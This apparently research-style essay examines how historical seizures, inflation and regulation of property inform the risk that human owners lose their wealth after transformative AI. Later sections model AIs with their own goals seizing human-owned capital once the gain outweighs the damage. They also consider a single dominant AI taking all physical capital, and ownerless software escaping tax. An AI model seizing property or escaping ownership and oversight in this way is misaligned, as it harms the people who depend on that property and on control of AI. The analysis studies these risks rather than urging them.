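In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) calls the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome of advanced AI, which he presents as unlikely. He is mainly concerned with the loss of the skills, habits and ties that let people look after themselves. Colonial governments confiscated land, took children from their parents and suppressed rituals and ways of making a living. Communities then struggled to join the new economy or keep up the old one.

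Carvalho thinks AI could cause a similar collapse without anyone intending it. Suppose a program improves from beating half of all human coders to beating 85%. A student who hears of this may decide not to learn to code. If enough students do the same, the program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving further, and firms would then have more reason to use it. Young people would also have fewer skilled adults to learn from. Carvalho expects a rich elite with its own machines to have little reason to stop this.

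Among the Cherokee, by contrast, the loss of land seems to have come before the loss of skills. In the decades before removal, they adopted the tools of a technologically stronger society and became more literate and productive. Gregg and Wishart find that removal interrupted this progress and reduced the nation's skills. Contact with better technology did the Cherokee less harm than losing their land. Carvalho's mechanism could still matter for owners, because people need knowledge to defend what they own. Many Native American families lost their plots under the Dawes Act to lawyers and dealers who understood the paperwork better.

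### What a shared legal system was worth

The cases only partly support Assadi's hope that a shared legal system would keep human owners safe. The Dawes Act brought Native Americans further into American property law, and they lost 90 million acres under it. India's princes lived under the same constitution as everyone else and won their case in the Supreme Court, but Parliament then amended the constitution.

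In these cases shared law mostly changed how people lost their property and how fast. It could still make a real difference, since the princes collected their incomes for two decades and Mexican villagers sometimes won cases against Spanish landowners. But a ruling protected people only when somebody with power had a reason to carry it out. Spain's kings had a reason because they wanted villages that could pay tribute. Jackson had none because he wanted the Cherokee gone.

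Legal recognition can also help the descendants of people it failed to protect. According to Lorincz's review of Banner's later book *Possessing the Pacific*, Banner concludes that differences in how colonisers first treated native title have shaped claims for redress in recent decades. Britain signed a treaty with Māori chiefs in New Zealand in 1840, and their descendants have used it to win land and money. Britain treated Australia as if nobody owned it, and Australian courts rejected that idea only in 1992.

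Such claims can still fail against people who now hold the land. In 2001 a federal court in New York awarded the Cayuga Nation $248 million for land that the state had bought illegally two centuries earlier. An appeals court threw out the award in 2005, ruling that the claim had come too late and would disrupt the present owners' settled expectations.

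## What surviving claims were worth to savers

The Cayuga had a sound claim to their land until a court decided that it came too late. The problem for savers with shares and government bonds is usually that inflation, taxes or controls on money leave their claims worth very little, even if courts go on recognising those claims for generations.

### The world in one portfolio

Suppose a saver in London at the end of 1899 wanted to protect her money against anything that might happen to one country. She could have invested in almost the whole world. The Foreign and Colonial trust had been selling small investors a spread of foreign government bonds since 1868, and London brokers dealt in shares from every continent. Imagine she split her money among eleven large stock markets in proportion to their size, bought government bonds in the same proportions, and had heirs who reinvested everything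 until the end of 2019.

The market sizes in the table come from Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*. The results compound average yearly returns published by the Financial Planning Association (2021), and they allow for inflation but not for taxes or brokers' fees.

| Market | Share of world stock market, end of 1899 | £1 in shares became | £1 in government bonds became |
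|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 24.2% | £620 | £9.60 |
| United States | 14.5% | £1,900 | £10.80 |
| Germany | 12.6% | £49 | Nothing |
| France | 11.2% | £55 | £1.40 |
| Russia | 5.9% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Austria-Hungary | 5.0% | £3.30 | 1p |
| Belgium | 3.4% | £22 | £1.80 |
| Australia | 3.4% | £2,700 | £8.50 |
| South Africa | 3.2% | £3,800 | £9.60 |
| Netherlands | 2.5% | £390 | £8.50 |
| Italy | 2.0% | £14 | 34p |
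| All eleven together | 87.9% | £750 | £5.60 |

Russia's figures are zero because the Bolsheviks seized companies and cancelled the tsar's debts by decree. German bonds are at zero because of the inflation of 1922–23. The usual average for those bonds, a loss of 1.2% a year, excludes that inflation. The returns are in each country's own currency, but adding them together is reasonable because exchange rates have roughly followed differences in inflation over such long periods (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Credit Suisse Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2018*).

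The saver's shares grew about 750-fold over 120 years, or 5.7% a year. She had put about half of her money into the American, British, South African and Australian markets, which produced 96% of the final sum. She lost all of the 7% she had put into Russia. If her Russian shares had done as well as the rest, her yearly return would have been about 0.06 percentage points higher.

Someone who held only one country's shares could have ended up with anything from nothing to £3,800 for each pound invested. That choice would not have looked reckless in 1899, when Russia and Austria-Hungary were two of the six largest markets, both bigger than South Africa's.

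How much the family spends matters as much as where it invests, and hardly any family reinvests everything for four generations. The world index in the Financial Planning Association's figures returned 5.2% a year. If the family had earned that steadily and spent 4% of the fund each year, £1 would have grown to about £3.30 by 2019. World output grew more than thirtyfold over the same period, so the family would have become richer while its share of the world's wealth shrank greatly. At Germany's average return of 3.3%, the same rate of spending would have reduced £1 to 37p.

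An average return also doesn't show when the losses came. According to Dimson and colleagues, German shares worth £100 at the start of 1939 were worth £12 at the end of 1948 and about £540 at the end of 1959. Japanese shares fell from £100 to £4 and had recovered only to about £67 by 1959. Savers who had to sell their shares in 1948 to buy food got nothing from the recovery.

### The American exception

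Economists long relied on American records to estimate what shares earn. This risks survivorship bias, like judging old fortunes only by the families that kept them. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) tried to correct this in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* by collecting inflation-adjusted share prices from 39 markets, going back to the 1920s. They left out dividends, so their results are close to what happened to the capital of a rentier who spent her dividends.

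Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the fastest of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, the American rate turns $1 into about $24, and the median rate into $1.80. An earlier version of these estimates, in Goetzmann and Jorion's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), put the median at about 1.5%, which would have turned $1 into $3. Estimates for lesser-known markets depend on how researchers handle patchy old records.

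The United States stands out less in figures that include dividends. Across the 21 countries covered by the Financial Planning Association, the median real return on shares is 4.6% a year, compared with 6.5% in the United States. South Africa did better than the United States, and it also ranks first in the 2026 yearbook, according to Daily Investor's *South Africa has the best-performing stock market in the world*. But all 21 countries have continuous market records, which most countries lack, so this comparison also has some survivorship bias.

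Dimson and his co-authors add Russia and China to their world index and assume that investors there lost everything in 1917 and 1949, though they accept that some owners salvaged a little, for example if a Chinese company had assets in Hong Kong. China was about 0.3% of the world market in 1900, so its loss barely affects the average. They consider generalising from the United States a more serious error. The US market has grown from nothing in 1792 to about three-fifths of the world's total.

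The yearbook counts foreigners' losses on Russian shares in 2022 as a second wipe-out, Investment Officer reports, though this time many of the holders still had legal title. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Moscow stopped foreigners from selling, Western sanctions blocked much of the remaining trade, and index compilers marked the shares down to practically nothing.

### Railways, and companies nobody could buy

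Our saver also needed protection against picking the wrong industry. In 1900 railways made up 63% of the value of the American stock market and almost half of the British one. They are now less than 1% of the American market. About 80% of the value of American companies listed in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*.

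American railway shares have beaten the American market since 1900, even though railways have shrunk as a share of it. An industry can shrink in this way and still pay its owners well. Suppose a railway is worth $100 million, never grows and pays out $7 million a year. If the rest of the market grows from $60 million to $5 billion, the railway falls from over 60% of the total to 2%, but its shareholders still earn 7% every year, which they can spend or invest in whatever is growing.

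British railway shareholders had no such choice after 1948, when the government nationalised the lines. It compensated them with government stock that paid 3% a year, in amounts based on recent share prices. A holder who received £1,000 of stock was still collecting £30 a year in 1978, but prices had risen more than sixfold, so the £30 bought less than £5 had in 1948.

Even an investor who held every share on every exchange would have missed companies that did not need to raise money from the public. Many manufacturers in 1900 belonged to families and sold no shares to outsiders. Henry Ford started his car company in 1903 with about a dozen investors. One was Rosetta Couzens, a schoolteacher whose brother worked for Ford. She invested $100 and received about $260,000 when Ford bought out the other shareholders in 1919. The public could not buy Ford shares until 1956, after cars had been transforming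 the economy for half a century.

Millidge's worry about index funds applies to Anthropic too. Until Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a fund that held every listed share in the world would have owned a stake in the company only indirectly, through Amazon and Google, which had invested earlier.

### The German inflation

Germany paid for the First World War mostly by borrowing from its own citizens, and then printed money to cover its deficits. In November 1923 it replaced the old mark at a rate of a trillion to one. The government's war debt of 154 billion marks was then worth about 15 pfennigs, so the state had escaped it without repudiating any bonds. Farmers and companies also escaped their debts, at their lenders' expense.

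The courts had added to savers' losses by ruling that debts could be repaid at face value, however little the mark would buy. At the end of November 1923, Germany's supreme court ruled that a lender need not accept worthless paper marks as full repayment of a mortgage. A 1925 law restored mortgages to 25% of their original gold value. Most government bonds were restored to only 2.5%, though people who had held theirs since before July 1920 could get up to 12.5%. The zero in the table therefore slightly understates what patriotic savers recovered if they had never sold their bonds.

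German shareholders did better because their shares were claims on factories rather than on fixed sums of marks. By the yearbook's figures, German shares held from the start of 1914 to the end of 1928 kept about 40% of their real value.

### A promise to pay in gold

American lenders thought they had protected themselves against this kind of loss. Most long-term American bonds contained a gold clause, which promised payment in gold coin of a fixed weight or its equivalent. In June 1933 Congress cancelled these clauses in public and private debts. In January 1934 President Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35, and creditors argued that each dollar they had lent now entitled them to $1.69 (35/20.67).

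The Supreme Court decided against the bondholders by five votes to four in February 1935. In one case, the holder of a railway bond wanted $38.10 for a $22.50 interest coupon. The Court held that private contracts could not limit Congress's power over the currency. In another, John Perry wanted $16,931.25 for a $10,000 government bond. The majority said that Congress had acted unconstitutionally in breaking the government's own promise, but it gave Perry nothing extra because he had not shown any loss of buying power.

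On that narrow point the Court was right. American prices were about a tenth lower in 1935 than in 1918, when the government had issued Perry's bond, so $10,000 bought more than it had then. Debts with gold clauses exceeded a year's national output, and many borrowers could not have paid 69% more. The economist Randall Kroszner found that corporate bond prices rose after the ruling, which suggests that lenders gained more from their debtors' survival than they lost from the clause's removal. But lenders had lost their protection against later inflation, and by 1951 prices were nearly twice as high as in 1935.

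Perry's case is awkward for anyone who relies on a credible commitment written into a contract. The government had made its promise in the plainest terms, and its own highest court agreed that it had broken that promise, yet it paid nothing for the breach.

### Low interest by order

After 1945 governments with large war debts used a quieter method called financial repression, holding interest rates below inflation while making it hard for savers to put their money elsewhere. From 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept the yield on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5%. An American who held $1,000 of these bonds from 1945 to 1951 collected about $150 in interest. Prices rose by 44% over the same period, so the bonds and interest together were then worth about $800 in 1945 money.

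British savers fared worse over a longer period. In 1946 the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, began selling a government stock that paid 2.5% a year and that holders could never demand repayment of. When yields on such stocks reached 15% in 1974, £100 of it fetched about £17 (2.50/0.15). Prices had nearly quadrupled since 1946, so that £17 was worth less than £5 in 1946 money. Until 1979, exchange controls also made it difficult for savers to move their money abroad.

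Carmen Reinhart and Belen Sbrancia estimated in 2011 that reducing war debts in this way saved the American and British governments an average of 3–4% of national output a year between 1945 and 1980. Some of that came back to savers as lower taxes. A pensioner with bonds and little taxable income would have received little of it, while a young worker with no bonds gained.

### The fall in European wealth

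Piketty and Zucman find that wealth fell sharply relative to income with the shocks of the world wars. They estimate that private wealth in France, Germany and Britain was worth six to eight years of national income before 1914. Piketty puts it at two to three years by 1950.

A fall in the ratio of wealth to income exaggerates what owners lost if incomes grew. If wealth drops from seven years of income to three while real income rises by half, the remaining wealth equals 4.5 years of the original income, so owners have lost 36% of their wealth. They are still much poorer than before relative to people who live on wages.

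Piketty estimates that physical destruction from war explains between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in France, about a third in Germany and very little in Britain. The British lost more through their foreign assets, which were worth nearly two years of national income in 1914. French foreign assets were worth more than one year of national income. By 1950, both countries' net foreign assets were close to zero.

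The effect of inflation is harder to separate from these foreign losses. A Frenchman might have sold American railway shares during the First World War and lent the money to his government. French prices rose roughly a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950. His loss appears in the national accounts as a fall in foreign assets, but inflation caused it. Landlords lost through rent controls, which cut the value of houses without changing who owned them.

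Nobody has a precise figure for the effect of tax, because much of it came through savings that people could no longer afford to make. In some places tax also took wealth directly. In 1945 France imposed a one-off tax of up to 20% on large fortunes and took up to 100% of the largest wartime gains.

Piketty's estimates of pre-war wealth may also be too high. Waldenström (2021), in *Wealth and History*, reviews newer research that puts it at about 4.5 years of national income in Britain, rather than Piketty and Zucman's seven, and at five years in Germany, rather than their six. The economist Jakob Madsen found that the older British series counted wealth in southern Ireland but not the income earned there. That series also shows wealth falling by more than three years of income between 1913 and 1920, just when it switches to a different source. A large part of the British fall may therefore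 never have happened. Waldenström found no comparable revision for France, where the case for a real collapse remains strong.

He also thinks the spread of home ownership and pension savings did more to change who owned wealth than wars and taxes did. On this view, the richest 1% lost much of their share, in Britain and elsewhere, partly because millions of other people acquired homes and pension savings.

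### What a spread of assets could not do

The saver of 1899 could protect herself against the failure of any one country or industry by spreading her money across several. Holding both shares and bonds helped too. Each has lost more than 70% of its real value several times since 1900, but Dimson and colleagues find that a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds never lost more than half.

Spreading savings across countries gave a saver much less protection against events that struck most countries together. The world bond index lost 45% of its real value during the First World War and 46% between 1939 and 1948. World shares, including dividends, fell 54% in the three years from 1929, and no choice of countries could have avoided that loss entirely.

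Buying foreign securities did not protect her from her own government either. In 1940 and 1941 the British Treasury ordered residents to hand over many of their American securities, which it needed to pay for arms, while Americans who owned the same shares kept them. The Treasury paid residents the market price in pounds, and exchange controls then kept most of that money in Britain.

A saver in Berlin would have lost her foreign holdings a generation earlier. The United States seized German-owned property when it entered the war in 1917, and Britain and France had already taken control of German-owned property in their own countries. The Treaty of Versailles let the victors keep or sell these assets and left Germany to compensate the owners, which it did largely in marks that were rapidly losing value.

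## How far the record applies to owners after transformative AI

Owners who kept their property through past upheavals, or got a good price for it, usually had something a stronger party wanted. Some of that leverage would disappear once AI did nearly all work, but some could last as long as elections and courts did.

| Source of leverage | A case where it helped owners | Would a human shareholder still have it? |
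|---|---|---|
| Labour or skill | Former samurai found posts in Japan's new government | No, once AI does nearly all work |
| New money to invest | England's government respected its lenders after 1688 | Yes, while the state relies on private savings |
| Arms | Mexican governors with armed men protected the mills they profited from | Only if states let private owners command armed machines |
| Votes | Japan's former landlords won a further payment in 1965 | Yes, while elections decide who governs |
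| Taxes | Spain left Mexican villages some common land because it wanted their tribute | Hardly, because a machine can yield the same revenue under another owner |
| A legal system shared with the strong | English widows without the vote kept their land because voters held similar titles | At first, and later only if powerful people or AIs hold similar claims |
| Foreign enforcement | French warships backed the former colonists' claims on Haiti | Only if a strong foreign state takes the owner's side |

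People could keep the vote long after their skills lose their value, since democracies do not require voters to be useful. But Mowshowitz doubts that an electorate would keep real power once it was no longer a source of economic or military strength.

Owners' threats to leave would also be weaker. A company can copy its software to another country in minutes, but it cannot move a data centre or a power station, so their owners face the same obsolescing bargain as owners of oil wells.

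Shareholders would at least have clear titles. But Beraja and Yuchtman (2025), in *Generalized Disruption*, expect conflict over things that AI makes valuable before anyone has settled who owns them, such as online writing that trains AI models and city streets that driverless cars use. They think courts and regulators will have to define these rights. A writer whose work trained a model is in some ways like a villager who grazed a cow by custom, because both depended on something before the law had decided whether it was theirs.

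### What owners could and could not stop in 2026

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The health workers' union behind the tax expected it to raise $100 billion, so the billionaires' $378 million campaign cost them less than 0.4% of what they stood to pay.

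Billionaires had also put a counter-measure, Proposition 42, on the same ballot, and it passed, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The measure bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026).

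Borretti thinks the rich have little political power, and this result is evidence against that view, at least for now. The billionaires could fund a campaign and credibly threaten to leave a state that relies heavily on their income tax. That threat would be weaker against a national government, which can restrict what people take abroad. The vote was also close. The tax would have passed if three voters in a hundred had changed sides, and the union plans to try again in 2028. In Washington state, where the campaign was far cheaper, voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million.

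AI companies had less control over what the federal government did with their products. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable models. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026) describes the controls as "unprecedented".

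Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company did so under pressure from the administration. By October the government had a framework for releasing advanced models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

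Nobody lost a share in any of this. The government got what it wanted by controlling how the companies used their property, much as it did with the railways in 1917. This makes the wartime confiscation Borretti describes look less necessary. But a share in a company barred from selling its best product can still lose most of its value, even when the shareholder's title is secure. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal policy as a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which makes that risk hard to price.

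### What a seizure would destroy

In the earlier model, a seizure benefits those who carry it out if the share of total wealth it destroys, *d*, is smaller than the share they take, *h*. Most of the damage in past seizures came from four sources, and how much of that damage a seizure would still cause after transformative AI depends on who holds power.

| Source of damage | Human government with obedient AI | Many AIs with their own goals | One dominant AI |
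|---|---|---|---|
| Workers slow down | No | Only if they fear for their own earnings | No |
| New managers do worse | Yes, if officials give bad orders | Probably not, as AIs already manage | No |
| Other owners invest less | Yes, while the state needs private investment | Yes, if they think they may be next | No other owners |
| Rivals react | Yes, while there are strong rival states | Yes, if other AIs lose and can punish | No rivals |

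### A human government with obedient AI

The record gives some support to Borretti's claim that AI workers would keep working after a seizure. Taiwan's rice yields held up without the landlords, and German companies recovered from a change of owner but not from the loss of skilled managers. A government with obedient AI would have no reason to dismiss the AI systems that ran the factories, so it could avoid the more damaging of these two losses.

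However, obedient AIs could make bad management worse. Lenin changed course in 1921 because peasants had resisted, but officials would get no such warning from machines that carried out every order. In 1958, Chinese officials had cooking pots and farm implements melted down for steel, and obedient AIs would carry out a similar order efficiently. Asking the AIs for advice first could help only if officials were willing to take it.

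Investors would also react, and their reaction would reduce output more when growth is fast. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year, and a seizure frightens investors enough to cut that to 2.8%. After ten years the economy is 2% smaller than it would have been. If growth falls in the same proportion from 30% to 28%, the economy is 14% smaller after ten years than it would have been.

On the other hand, a state with a fast-growing economy could soon replace capital that fled. An economy that lost a tenth of its capital would need about three and a half years to rebuild it at 3% growth, but only about five months at 30%. And if the state could finance new machines itself, as in the state-owned economy that Trammell and Patel describe, it would not need private investors' confidence.

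A government would lose more by seizing property if investors could move to rival states. Those states might also retaliate if their own citizens owned shares in the seized companies. In a war, though, a government may take enemy citizens' property first, as the United States did with German property in 1917, so foreign shareholders do not always protect a company.

In late 2026 private investors were still paying for most AI chips and data centres, so a government that seized them would have risked losing a good deal of investment. That risk would fall sharply if states began to build and finance their own. Even then, a democratic government might take only the largest fortunes. Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution, possibly including confiscation, if voters stay in control while inequality becomes extreme. A law that spared everyone below a clear limit, as Taiwan's did, would not affect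 the woman with one $83 share and would probably alarm few other small owners.

### Many AIs with goals of their own

AIs that wanted things for themselves might not keep working after a seizure. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that such AIs would shirk if someone else kept everything they produced, as unfree people have done. It cites research finding that the end of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86%, and that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

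The cases of unfree labour involve taking from workers, whereas human shareholders would not be working. An AI that kept its own wages would have no obvious reason to work more slowly because someone else had stopped receiving dividends. It would slow down only if it thought its own savings might be taken next, which is Assadi's argument. The evidence on unfree labour is therefore better support for giving AIs property than for expecting AIs to protect human property.

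Windfall Trust also concedes that unfree labour often made the people who controlled it very rich while making everyone else poorer. It still thinks humans should prefer AIs with rights, because the economy would grow faster. If AIs took half of everything but growth rose from 10% a year to 20%, humans would make up the loss in about eight years and be ahead from then on. The calculation assumes humans could keep their half.

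Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model what might happen to that half. In their model, output depends on physical capital, *K*, and on thinking, which people (*H*) or AI can supply:

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Production needs both physical capital and thinking. A program that can perform heart surgery is useless without a robot to hold the scalpel. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, copies of it become plentiful and machines become the scarce input, so nearly all income goes to the owners of robots, computers and other physical capital. The shares going to human work and AI software both shrink towards zero. If that is right, the woman with the Anthropic share may receive little of this income unless the company also comes to own a great deal of hardware.

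Growiec and colleagues then suppose that AIs begin to control their own earnings but respect people's ownership of physical capital. People and AIs each accumulate machines in what the researchers call a dual economy. The AI part grows much faster than the human part, so the human share of the total approaches zero. Inequality among people might even decline, because none of them would own the fast-growing part any longer.

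With some invented growth rates, one can see how long this might take. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and it grows at 3% a year, while AIs own 1% and theirs grows at 30%. After *t* years the human share is

99 × 1.03^*t* / (99 × 1.03^*t* + 1.30^*t*)

The human share of wealth falls to about half after 20 years and below 1% after 40, by which time people are more than three times as rich as at the start. But if a seizure would destroy 5% of all wealth, AIs as a group would gain from one until the human share fell below 5%, after about 32 years. AIs would probably be too weak to try it at first, so human owners would face perhaps two decades in which AIs could take their property and would still gain by doing so. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals.

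Owners could also lose track of what they own. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a newsletter that software writes, sends out and charges for, and that keeps running after every record of its owner has disappeared. AIs can also create other AIs that nobody asked for. If the authorities cannot find an owner to tax, such software can undercut businesses that do pay tax. Fagan suggests treating it like abandoned property. A company would own software running on a server that it alone uses, while software in the cloud would belong to the first party to gain access and take custody, and governments could pay bounties for capturing it. This would give the software an owner, but ownership would depend on continuing to control it, and a human who had only an old title might lose the software.

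### One dominant AI

Assadi accepts that his argument fails against a single AI that needs nobody and can defeat everyone, because it would lose practically nothing by seizing property. Growiec and colleagues note that such an AI could take all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, including zero. They leave this case out of their policy analysis because taxes and benefits would no longer matter.

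None of the leverage in the table would help human owners in that case. Even conquerors with an enormous advantage, such as the Spanish in Mexico, needed people to grow maize, so the record has no real example of a power that needed nobody. People's property would depend entirely on the AI's goals, and therefore on how well its makers had built it.

### Why owners might fare better or worse than in the past

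Abundance is the most common reason for hope. If output grew 30% a year, it would be a hundred times larger in about 18 years, and 1% of it would then equal everything the world produces today. A small tax could then keep everyone in comfort. Mowshowitz agrees that it could, but he calls such support charity because people without leverage could not insist on it.

As the world gets richer, supporting a person takes a smaller fraction of its wealth, but honouring someone's claim to 1% of all wealth still takes 1%. Abundance therefore protects owners of enormous stakes much less than it protects people who want only a house and enough to eat.

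Even modest human needs may take up a lot of resources on a crowded planet. Farms cover close to half of the world's habitable land, so an AI that wanted land for solar panels would give up a lot by leaving them alone. An AI economy that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole Earth alone and give up very little.

AI might also follow the law more faithfully than people have. Georgia ignored the Supreme Court's ruling for the Cherokee and easily found officials and settlers who would go along. If the machines that policed a country refused illegal orders, a president could not defy a court in this way. Owners would be safer than in the past, but they would still be exposed to a change in the law, which is how India's princes lost their incomes.

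Borretti doubts that such obedience could last. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* he compares a superhuman AI's built-in duties towards people to the compulsions of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who wants to be rid of them. This is only an analogy, not evidence, and it may not hold, because a person with the disorder usually has other wishes that the compulsions frustrate, while an AI might simply want to do what the law requires.

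Faster change is worse for owners. English landlords had about two decades to adjust while their rents fell by a quarter. An economy growing at 30% a year would grow as much in little more than two years as one growing at 3% does in twenty. Owners would have less time to sell assets that were likely to lose value, and a legislature might have time for only one or two attempts at getting the rules right.

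A loss could also be permanent. French émigrés, heirs of Jewish families with property in East Germany, and Ugandan Asians all recovered some of what they had lost after a change of regime. A regime that used machines as police might never fall, and then nobody could reopen old claims. Families also could not recover through work, the way American slaveholders' sons did.

### Who would control the capital

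Several proposals would give people who own little a claim on the machines' output. Trammell and Ho rank them by how much control each gives people over the capital itself, and the table lists them from least control to most.

| Arrangement | What a citizen has | What she relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners of the machines decide to give | Their goodwill |
| Universal basic income | A regular payment from the state | A state that can tax companies and still wants to pay her |
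| Sovereign wealth fund | Payments or services from shares that the state owns | A state that runs the fund for her benefit |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in her own name | Courts that enforce company law |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines she can redirect, shut down or destroy | Being able to keep and use the switch |

If a company moves abroad, a government that relies on taxing it may lose the income. A wealth fund with shares in the company would still receive dividends. Citizens who owned shares directly would too, without relying on the state to pass the money on. But a state that voted a large stake aggressively might have more influence over the company than millions of small shareholders who rarely agreed.

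The state could also give people cash and let them buy shares. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons why it might not. People who are used to living on wages might save too little. Concentrated ownership might endanger everyone, for example if the richest could command swarms of drones. And a large fund might manage money more cheaply and invest in private companies that are closed to small investors, as Ford was until 1956.

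The rich might keep paying for everyone else without any policy requiring it, if each robot owner cooperated only with other owners who also gave. Trammell and Ho think a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

So far the AI companies' own plans are mostly philanthropic. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. If each 50% rise were measured from the previous one, the fund could reach 15% of the company after a tenfold increase in value.

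The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic mentions workers whose jobs AI disrupts as one concern. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the people the fund helps will not hold the shares. Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). These commitments are large, but a displaced worker would still depend on decisions that other people make.

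Growiec and colleagues compare policies by their effect on inequality, assuming that people stay in control of AI. They find that taxing the use of AI software would eventually do little to reduce inequality, because almost no income would go to software. Taxing physical capital and sharing out the revenue would reduce it much more. At a tax rate of 100%, everyone would receive an equal income from the machines, although a few people would still legally own them.

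Those few would have a reason to lobby for slower growth in the payments. If a basic income rose by 3% a year while income from capital rose by 30%, then after ten years the payment would be only about a tenth as large, relative to capital income, as it was at the start. Shares that people owned themselves would keep up automatically. Growiec and colleagues speculate that such ownership would also give owners less reason to evade tax or move their capital.

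They add that people must not be able to sell these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. The plots that Native American families lost under the Dawes Act show the risk. A ban on sales would protect people who were desperate for cash or might be cheated by a dealer, but it would also prevent them from selling if they saw the government preparing to cut the dividends.

### Evidence that would help to decide

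Share prices could show whether a seizure alarms other owners. If a government took one AI company and shares in other industries fell too, that would support Assadi's view that seizure does general damage. If only that company's shares fell, Borretti's view would look stronger. The order of June 2026 came before Anthropic's shares began trading, so there was no public price from which to measure its cost to shareholders. A similar order now would affect the share price within minutes.

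A highly automated factory that changed hands by force would test the claim about AI workers more directly. Researchers could compare how its output changed with how output changed at similar factories that kept their owners. If output held steady, that would show that owners could no longer count on the damage from a seizure to protect them, especially if the government had also stopped relying on private money for new factories.

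A good test of whether AI will uphold the law would have a head of government or a company's chief executive order an AI to transfer assets without legal authority, while the AI believed the order was real. Refusals would support Scott Alexander's hope that existing rules will carry over. They would be more convincing if no single person could retrain the AI to comply.

The most useful figure for measuring dilution would be the fraction of new wealth that existing owners capture, which Millidge guesses is less than half. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the gains of people who held a broad range of assets with the growth of all private wealth, including the value of companies that had not yet gone public. They would also need to count the assets that AIs control for their own purposes. If those assets began to grow quickly, the human share of wealth could be shrinking even while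 stock indexes reached new highs.
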